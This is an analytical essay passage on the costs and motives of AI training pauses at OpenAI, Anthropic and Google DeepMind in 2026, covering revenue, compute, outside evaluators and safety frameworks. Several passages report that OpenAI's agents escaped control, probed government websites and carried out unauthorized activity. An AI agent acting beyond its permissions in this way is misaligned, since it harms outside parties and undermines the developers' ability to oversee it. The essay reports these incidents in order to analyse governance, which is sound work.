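| Second | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | about $13.5 billion | $17.0 billion |

刘 gives the OpenAI figures for the first two quarters. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and the table adds it back. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is calculated from the growth rates in its stock-market filing. As in earlier comparisons, Anthropic counts more of its sales through cloud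 partners as revenue than OpenAI does, so the revenue gap is smaller than it looks.

These losses include non-cash expenses such as stock pay, which dilutes existing shareholders. Even so, OpenAI's revenue was far from covering its costs. By the end of September its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter. That would just have covered its average quarterly compute bill for the year, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

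OpenAI therefore depends on investors to make up the difference. It had raised about 50% more than Anthropic by the time of Epoch AI's estimates, though the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its November share sale may have removed that advantage. OpenAI is also preparing for a share sale. Its July plan put long-term compute spending at $856 billion, about 17 times its annualized revenue in September. Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion are about 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's total is a target and may include spending it could still cancel, but both companies need revenue to keep growing fast to cover these amounts.

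OpenAI would have owed its compute bill with or without the pauses, so the main risk was that revenue from later models would arrive late. If the pauses set all of OpenAI's revenue growth back by 25 days, and revenue was growing 50% a quarter, it would be about 10% below plan on any given date. On quarterly revenue of $10 billion, the shortfall would be roughly $1 billion, which would make the adjusted loss about a tenth larger.

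The company could survive a loss of that size if its investors stayed patient, but there were signs that some were not. The day after the August announcement, 刘 reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth and wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. In October, OpenAI's annualized revenue turned out to be $20 billion below a figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A company in that position can probably pause for a few weeks, but it would have trouble explaining a six-month pause.

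OpenAI's compute doesn't seem to have made the pauses much easier. With 20% more research compute than Anthropic, it would need nearly ten months to make up for 25 days without any research. It stopped only part of its research, so it had less to make up, but Anthropic's compute was also growing faster. OpenAI benefited more from choosing a less disruptive kind of pause in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning but continued much of its other research and had a new model almost ready to sell.

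### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by September, but it scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so OpenAI was at least level with its closest rival between the two pauses. Both companies had released successors by November, and these scored about the same on the index.

OpenAI's sales didn't visibly suffer either. Its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, which included the August slowdown and most of the September pause, while Anthropic's grew by about 47%. Dina relays Bloomberg's explanation that the extra business came from new models, large price cuts and more work on AI agents. Price cuts are a costly way to win customers, so the growth doesn't prove that OpenAI was unharmed, but there is no sign that customers left because it had stopped some training.

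The results show that a frontier developer could stop some of its most important training for a few weeks without losing its position within the next two months. It is too early to conclude that the pauses did OpenAI no harm. Astra was well advanced by August, and Altman had said that the delay would affect later releases. If the large run was meant for a model in early 2027, the effect of delaying it wouldn't have appeared in the November tests or the third-quarter accounts. We also don't know how far ahead OpenAI would have been if it had trained throughout.

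In the second week of September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other AI companies, according to the Bloomberg report that Siddiqui describes. He admitted that this might be hard to arrange because competitors might refuse. OpenAI has since publicly supported common limits. Less than two weeks after Altman's remarks, it stopped training its most capable models without waiting for other companies.

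### Restraint, repair or relief

OpenAI's pauses have at least three possible explanations. The company may have chosen to give up some progress for safety. It may have had little choice, because it had lost control of some of its agents and had to repair its systems before continuing. Or it may have been short of compute and found a respectable reason to use less of it for training.

The August slowdown was more plausibly an act of restraint. OpenAI had promised in its framework to pause at the critical threshold, and it slowed Astra's development when it suspected that Astra had reached that threshold. It acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's policy did play a part in the August slowdown, though the delay was short.

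OpenAI also held its largest run because it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. Isolating the research clusters better might have fixed a leak, but it wouldn't have provided that evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also increasing the compute it used to understand how its models reason and act.

The same report says that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were reaching the thresholds in it. The new rules might be stricter, since the old ones dealt poorly with the dangers of unreleased models. They might also leave OpenAI freer to continue training next time. Anthropic changed its own policy when it saw its next thresholds approaching, so OpenAI may not follow the 2023 version of its promise again.

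The need to fix security problems explains more of the timing. OpenAI stopped a lot of internal work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and at a conference in early August a member of its technical staff said that the company was slowing research to improve security, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it paused again straight after another incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months.

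OpenAI's 11-day pause to fix weaknesses in its internal systems was in its own interest, whatever it thought about the risks of future AI. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had found several such weaknesses, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, 华尔街见闻 reports. If the company had carried on as before, it could have expected lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps government intervention.

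Altman's remarks to staff also fit this reading. He described slowing down for safety as something for several companies to do together, because a company that did it alone would lose ground. OpenAI then paused alone, when it could hardly have avoided pausing. I think that repair best explains the September pause, and that the August pause combined repair and restraint.

The case that OpenAI paused to relieve its compute shortage is weaker, although the shortage was real. Reinforcement learning and internal agents run models in much the same way as customers do, so stopping them could free compute suited to serving customers. But OpenAI announced the August slowdown before it released Astra, and demand surged after the release. The September pause fits better, because it came about ten days after OpenAI closed Pro to new subscribers and also covered internal use of the models. But it began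 with an unplanned incident and lasted only 11 days. The shortage may have made the pause easier to accept without being the reason for it.

Skeptics have suggested other motives. Russian experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time, and thought publicity might be part of the decision. Commenters quoted by 刘 wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing OpenAI has published rules this out for the largest run. It is hard to believe of the September pause, because a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to announce that it had lost control of its agents again.

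OpenAI's records could settle much of this. The training schedule from before the July break-in would show whether the largest run was due to start in August or wasn't ready when OpenAI delayed it. Results from the runs OpenAI stopped would show whether those runs had been going well. Usage logs from the 25 days would show whether the chips stood idle, moved to other research or served customers. If OpenAI used most of them to serve customers and reopened Pro at the same time, the case for relief would be much stronger.

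The conditions for restarting would help show whether OpenAI paused out of restraint or only to fix its security. If it wrote down in August what evidence of alignment it needed, and kept the largest run on hold until it had that evidence, the pause was more than a security fix. If it restarted as soon as the clusters were secure, the alignment requirement probably had little effect. An outside evaluator could check this without publishing any details of the models.

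A pause right after an accident is a poor test of whether a company would slow down by choice, even with full access to the records. A better test would be a delay by a developer that had customers waiting for its next model and no recent incident forcing it to pause.

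## Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026

Anthropic's delay comes closer to that test than OpenAI's pauses did. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January at the earliest instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the change. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, so it was no longer bound by a promise to wait. It had also gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its new shareholders might have preferred the model sooner.

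### What Anthropic held back

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, including alignment.

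The delay applies to pretraining and not to the rest of the company's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Customers can still use the current models. But the essay also covered other ways in which Anthropic was slowing down, several of which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*:

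| Step | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first training stage of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones | 14 days per model, as an experiment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its programs for detecting misuse are good enough |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it tested the model and improved monitoring |

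Anthropic delayed pretraining one model by six weeks and separately paused the release of another. Johnson's article opens by treating the six-week delay as a pause in releasing a model. The release pause probably costs Anthropic more in the short term, because a finished model could already be earning money, while the model whose pretraining it delayed would not have reached customers for months.

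Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The condition includes no test that outsiders could apply, and the company decides for itself whether its progress is good enough.

### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

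The estimate is so low because most other research continues during the six weeks, and the January run can use the results. New chips also keep arriving. A fleet that grew as fast as Anthropic's compute spending, which quadruples each year, would grow by about 17% in six weeks. So the next model will probably arrive late but be somewhat better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

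The main loss is that researchers have to work with the older model for six weeks longer, which costs them time in the same way as a waiting period:

research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

A speed-up of 1.2 means that research goes 20% faster with the new model. The formula gives these losses:

| Research speed-up from the new model | Lost to a six-week delay | Lost to one 14-day wait |
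|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 0.7 days |
| 20% | 7 days | 2.3 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 4.7 days |
| 100% | 21 days | 7 days |

This calculation is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it gives the same two to three days if the new AI model would make research 5% to 8% faster. A six-week delay would slow progress more if Anthropic took it later, when each new model sped up research more.

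Moving the 100 employees to safety work could matter as much as delaying the run. If they were a tenth of the people working on capabilities, moving them would slow software progress by about 5.6% under the formula Tadepalli used, or 2.4 days over six weeks. The real loss may be smaller because AI agents also count as research labor, but it continues for as long as those employees stay on safety work.

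The waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic continues it. Lifland reports that following a 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay can exceed a single waiting period because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model, which is then delayed as well.

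Anthropic may not get the full two or four weeks. It adopted the rule as an experiment and could drop it just as waiting becomes a serious disadvantage. The rule also covers only models that "advance the frontier". If staff can use smaller updates immediately, research will slow less than forecast.

A bigger problem is that a company following the rule alone can't postpone a dangerous capability by more than its lead, unless its rivals slow down too. Suppose Anthropic is one week ahead of OpenAI when it is about to automate AI research, and the waiting period delays it by two weeks. OpenAI would then automate AI research first, only one week later than Anthropic would have without the wait.

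Anthropic's stated purpose was narrower than postponing dangerous AI. If that had been its main aim, two or three days would be a poor result. But if the company's security can stop a thief in January and couldn't have in November, the delay could prevent a serious loss without changing the date of any milestone. The AI Futures Project's figures don't measure that benefit, and outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic has achieved it.

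### What outside evaluators can confirm

Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to three outside organizations: METR, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture. In its September proposal for measuring AI development, Anthropic planned to give evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its compute.

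Evaluators could check the 14-day rule fairly easily from usage logs, which should record when a model finished training and when researchers began using it to improve later models. The pretraining delay is harder to check because they would need a dated training plan and, ideally, evidence that the company had set chips aside for November.

An earlier METR project suggests what the public might learn. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the old pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 21 months of the previous year's progress in one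 year.

Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report explains that the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where it had relied on redacted evidence.

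Training schedules are also commercially sensitive, so outsiders probably won't see the evidence behind the November delay. But METR could say that it had seen the original plan and that Anthropic had been ready to begin. Readers would have to trust METR's judgment, but that is better than trusting Anthropic's.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether evaluators inside Anthropic can stay independent and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. Karpf also expects that evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the employees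 around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

Payment is less of a problem for METR than Karpf suggests, because METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations. It does get model access and free usage from AI companies, and it uses some of that for its own research. It has also criticized Anthropic in public, calling the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in an October 2026 review. That is good evidence that METR will say unwelcome things, but its willingness to criticize doesn't give it the power to stop a training run.

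### How Anthropic can pay for it

Anthropic came close to covering its costs in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic lost $693 million over the first half, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. By this measure, only one of the three quarters was profitable, although Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a row.

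The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half came from accounting adjustments to debt that converts into shares. Anthropic depends much less than OpenAI on investors to get through a slow period.

The delay could save Anthropic money at first. If the company serves customers with the chips reserved for the delayed run, it may be able to rent less of the expensive short-term compute on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. The saving could plausibly reach several hundred million dollars if some of the rental contracts end at the right time.

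The larger cost would come later in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on sale. If Anthropic's revenue was growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, and the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% below plan on any given date. The shortfall would be about $2.7 billion in a quarter like the third. The true figure is probably much lower because older models and smaller updates would also bring in new revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, so it could absorb even the full amount.

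A long delay would be different because of what Anthropic has promised to spend. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure and spread over roughly two decades. Several of the companies it buys compute from are also its investors or competitors:

| Supplier | Size of the arrangement | Other interest |
|---|---|---|
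| Google | About $121.3 billion for cloud services | Reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, and competes with it through DeepMind |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion | Major investor |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Parent company of SpaceXAI |

The figure for the stake comes from The State of AI's *Industry & Platforms*, and the Amazon figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together Anthropic's finances before the company filed publicly. Google's figure rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first filing and its amendment.

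A long pause by Anthropic would give Google DeepMind more time to catch up, and Google's cloud business would still be owed its minimum payments. But Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value if Anthropic fell behind, and Anthropic might buy less compute in future. SpaceX has no stake in Anthropic on record, and it can end its contract on 90 days' notice. A six-week delay probably changes little for either supplier, but a company that paused for a year would depend on rivals for its hardware while they tried to overtake it.

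### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than competitors' and might reduce its revenue growth. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors. The warnings give Anthropic some legal protection if it slows down, but they don't commit it to doing so.

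The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect it against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The first version of the filing, from October 26, already included this but didn't say when the delay happened or which model it affected, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) points out.

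This may be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, since its length and purpose are similar. But a run due to start in November was not yet late on October 26, and the filing doesn't seem to have given alignment as a reason. If it was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before the share sale, and buyers who read the filing carefully knew roughly what was planned. Amodei's essay would then have added the dates and a second reason to a public decision. If it was a different delay, Anthropic has postponed pretraining for safety at least twice, so the November decision would look less like a one-time gesture.

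Anthropic's amended filing contains another possible reason for the delay. The company said on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet its *Responsible Scaling Policy*'s definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting it would trigger the security, monitoring and testing projects Anthropic had promised to carry out alone, so the company may already have had to do some of the work it planned for the six weeks.

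The rest of the filing gives investors little reason to expect long pauses. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic wouldn't go beyond evaluators on its own, but he also thought the company had understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be understandable in a document meant to sell shares, but it leaves the public with two accounts, the one in the filing and a more demanding one in Amodei's essays.

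### Who at Anthropic can choose to wait

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty on its first page.

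The directors can therefore approve a delay that costs shareholders money without showing that it will pay off later. But the duty doesn't require them to delay. They could decide that staying ahead serves humanity better, which is roughly what Anthropic argued when it withdrew its pledge. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people a dangerous model might harm can't use it to demand a delay.

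The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, provides a further check because it can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the board over a training delay, even if they all vote together. Strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes, which also limits their influence.

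This structure does more to protect the leaders' freedom to delay than to ensure that they use it. Investors have little formal power to stop Amodei and his colleagues from slowing down. The Trust can replace directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, so it can't count on stopping them if both want to go faster.

Investors can still influence Anthropic without votes, because it has promised to spend far more than it has in the bank, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise the rest. So far they haven't punished it. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened about 34% higher and then lost some of that gain. On the day of Amodei's announcement they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, Ortutay reports. The encryption rumor may explain much of the rise on November 30.

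### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already kept a strong model from most customers in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

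The danger seems to have been at least partly real. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much the model helped people find new ones.

The restriction lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies might have comparable models within six to 12 months, which would be eight to 14 months after Mythos Preview appeared. By that forecast, it gave up between a seventh and a quarter of the time it could have sold such a model to everyone without competition. Its researchers could keep using the model, so it gave up little or none of its research lead.

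There is no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $7.7 billion in two months. If general access to Mythos Preview would have raised revenue by 10%, the restriction cost Anthropic about $770 million. But the possible loss was limited because demand has usually exceeded Anthropic's capacity. A company short of capacity can't serve many more customers by adding a better model. It can only charge more for the same chips or sell the better model in place of an older one.

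Anthropic kept growing while it restricted Mythos Preview, with revenue 2.4 times as high in the second quarter as in the first. Still, withholding Mythos Preview was a clearer commercial sacrifice than delaying a model that didn't exist yet, because it was finished, customers wanted it, and rivals couldn't yet match it.

### Whether Anthropic has given up much of its lead

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to act on its mission. The claim is easier to believe for revenue than for the lead. Restricting Mythos Preview and holding back finished models both reduced sales, if only for a while. But the November delay affects one run, and by the AI Futures Project's figures it sets progress back by days.

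Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good also makes it hard to tell a sacrifice from an investment. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which responsible behavior attracts talented people and customers, and other companies copy it to compete. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If this works, a delay brings in recruits and goodwill that offset some of what the company loses. This benefit is part of the theory and isn't evidence of bad faith, but it means outsiders shouldn't count the whole six weeks as a loss.

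In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it already has and still influence its competitors.

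The company's behavior in September supports the skeptics. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Competition with OpenAI clearly affected Anthropic's plans even while its chief executive was arguing for restraint, though slowing research while releasing existing models isn't necessarily inconsistent. Karpf thought that Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to postpone going public.

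The timing of the November announcement also suited Anthropic. It had $81 billion in new money and had just released new versions of its top models, so customers weren't waiting for an overdue upgrade. Democrats had won a majority in the House of Representatives and were promising AI regulation, and Amodei used the same essay to say what the law should contain. Because conditions were unusually favorable, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with less money or a competitor well ahead. The timing doesn't show that the delay was insincere, since a company that wants to be careful might sensibly choose a time when delaying does it less harm.

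Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would rather companies paused AI research and development as soon as possible. All of Anthropic's steps together are tiny by that standard. They are still significant compared with what frontier developers had done before without a recent accident or a rule forcing them to act, mostly because Anthropic announced dates and gave outsiders access.

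Anthropic will find it harder to keep delaying in January, when the chips for the run will be ready, competitors will have had six more weeks, and the company will want back some of the engineers now working on safety. If it isn't satisfied with its security and extends the delay, the decision will be harder to attribute to convenient timing. If it starts on schedule, the evaluators could say whether security and alignment had improved enough to justify starting, provided that Anthropic tells them beforehand what would satisfy it.

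## Google DeepMind, whose parent owns the chips

Google DeepMind doesn't have the two financial problems that would make a long pause hard for Anthropic: renting chips from rivals and needing its next model to pay for them. Its parent, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind is the developer that can best afford to stop, but there is no public record of it pausing training for safety, and it released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

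### Google's chips and who gets them

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI. TPUs made up about 3.7 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia chips made up the rest.

TPUs are also cheap for DeepMind to use. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia chip of similar speed. DeepMind also doesn't have to pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's cost at under $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, well below what developers pay to rent Nvidia chips.

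About 3.4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were running in December 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that Google divided them roughly like this:

| Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's research, and its models in Google's consumer products | 0.97 million |
| DeepMind's models for Google Cloud's business customers | 0.60 million |
| Other cloud customers, including rival AI developers | 1.11 million |
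| Advertising, recommendations and other internal uses | 0.74 million |

The first two rows add up to DeepMind's total of about 1.6 million. The split is mostly guesswork, but it suggests that Google was renting out about as much compute as DeepMind used for everything except business customers.

Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on the company's compute, and that Google plans for its other businesses afterwards. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). His remarks suggest that Google is still confident in DeepMind, although some observers had argued that it was losing confidence. He also said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, so other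 users would quickly take any chips that DeepMind gave up.

### How much Alphabet could absorb

Most of Alphabet's profit comes from businesses that would keep running if DeepMind stopped training. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the division that includes Search and YouTube made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. Google Cloud made another $11.1 billion. The rest of Alphabet, which probably includes most of DeepMind's research, lost about $9.7 billion, less than a fifth of what those two divisions made.

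A delay would also do less damage to Alphabet's revenue, because its revenue is growing more slowly. The last row of this table shows how far below plan each company's revenue would be if a six-week delay set all of its growth back by six weeks:

| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $127.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $40.6 billion | –$0.6 billion | about –$13.5 billion |
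| Long-term spending commitments or plans, as a multiple of yearly revenue | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Revenue shortfall from a six-week setback | 2.5% | 16% | 17% |

Even 2.5% is too high for Alphabet, since a late model wouldn't delay all of its advertising and cloud sales. Rijo reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031. That is more than either AI company has promised to spend, but Alphabet has far more revenue to pay for it.

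Alphabet is profitable, but it is spending more cash than its businesses generate. In the third quarter, it spent $51.4 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment, while its businesses brought in $42.3 billion in cash. That left free cash flow of –$9.1 billion, compared with –$5.9 billion in the second quarter. Alphabet covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. It expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

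Alphabet's shortage of cash comes from its decision to build faster. If it had spent only as much on equipment as it did a year earlier, it would have had about $18 billion left over in the quarter. OpenAI, by contrast, would still be losing money if it stopped expanding.

Alphabet could easily pay for a six-month pause out of search profits, but a pause of several years would be riskier because those profits might shrink if DeepMind fell years behind. Google's leaders considered ChatGPT an existential threat to the search business as early as 2023. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is replacing search. 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, notes that Pichai credits the company's AI investments with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

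### Renting chips to a rival during a pause

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, supplies it with compute and competes with it. In autumn 2025 Anthropic committed to using up to a million TPUs, a deal that Bank of America analysts thought could bring Google $10 billion a year, according to Parameter. OpenAI and Meta have also signed cloud deals with Google. Google now sells complete TPU systems as well as renting them out. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud division's growth.

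If DeepMind paused, Google could therefore rent the spare chips to companies that were still training. Suppose that DeepMind has a million H100-equivalents for research, that a delayed final run would free 10 to 25% of them, and that Google can rent them out for $2 an hour. Suppose also that Anthropic takes them all and adds them to the 0.7 million H100-equivalents it had for research in December 2025. The formula Tadepalli used then gives Anthropic's gain:

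| What DeepMind stops for six weeks | Chips freed | Google's rental income | Progress Anthropic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 100,000–250,000 | $0.2–0.5 billion | 3–6 days |
| All research | 1 million | $2.0 billion | 3 weeks |

Both companies have grown since then, and Anthropic's gain would be smaller if its fleet has grown faster than DeepMind's. Google also couldn't arrange such short rentals for every chip. But there is demand for them, since Anthropic already buys a lot of short-term compute.

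Renting DeepMind's chips to Anthropic would move compute from the third-place developer to one of the leaders, so the most capable models would probably arrive sooner. Even the three days in the first row would cancel the effect of Anthropic's November delay, which the AI Futures Project estimated at two to three days.

The rental income makes a pause cheaper for Google only because another developer uses the chips. To slow the field as a whole, Google would have to keep them away from frontier training. If DeepMind stopped all research for six weeks and Google left the chips idle, it would lose $2 billion in rent, or about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit for the quarter. Google could instead use the chips to run existing models for its own customers. It could probably recover much of the lost rent, since Google Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in the second quarter. Alphabet can afford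 a pause that slows the field, but it would earn more by renting the chips to another developer.

Google's stake in Anthropic might make the race a little safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be more careful if its closest follower has less enmity, meaning that it minds losing less. If owning part of the leader reduced the follower's enmity from 0.6 to 0.5, a leader that was 0.3 ahead could hold a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5. A 14% stake may not change Google's attitude that much, and Google would still mind losing to OpenAI just as much.

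Alphabet's stakes in other AI companies can also raise or lower its profits. It recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments in the third quarter. An analyst quoted by Gerut attributes the loss to Alphabet's shares in SpaceX, while the Korean report *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) cites both SpaceX and Anthropic.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is Google's counterpart to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1, from April 2026, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes precautions. One of them covers models that substantially increase the harm from cyberattacks. Another covers models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost.

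When a model reaches one of these levels, the precautions Google requires depend on what it wants to do next:

| Precaution | Release to customers | Use inside Google | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards for models that speed up or automate AI research | Required | Required for high-risk uses | Not required |
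| Adequate protection of the weights against theft | Required | Required | Required |

If a new Gemini model could help criminals carry out devastating cyberattacks and DeepMind had no reliable way to make it refuse, Google couldn't release it widely. DeepMind could still continue to train it and use it to build a successor, and only poor security could stop that work.

Even the security requirement is flexible, because Google can judge its protection adequate if it matches what other developers give similar models. For a model that can automate AI research, Google recommends "Security level 4", the strictest level in the framework, but adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it. If OpenAI protected an equally capable model at level 3, Google could do the same and keep training.

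Google argues that strong security has little social value if other developers leave similar models poorly protected. That is partly right, since a thief who can't steal Google's model may steal another one. But a second poorly protected model still adds risk. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each of two models, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is 19%, compared with 10% for a single model.

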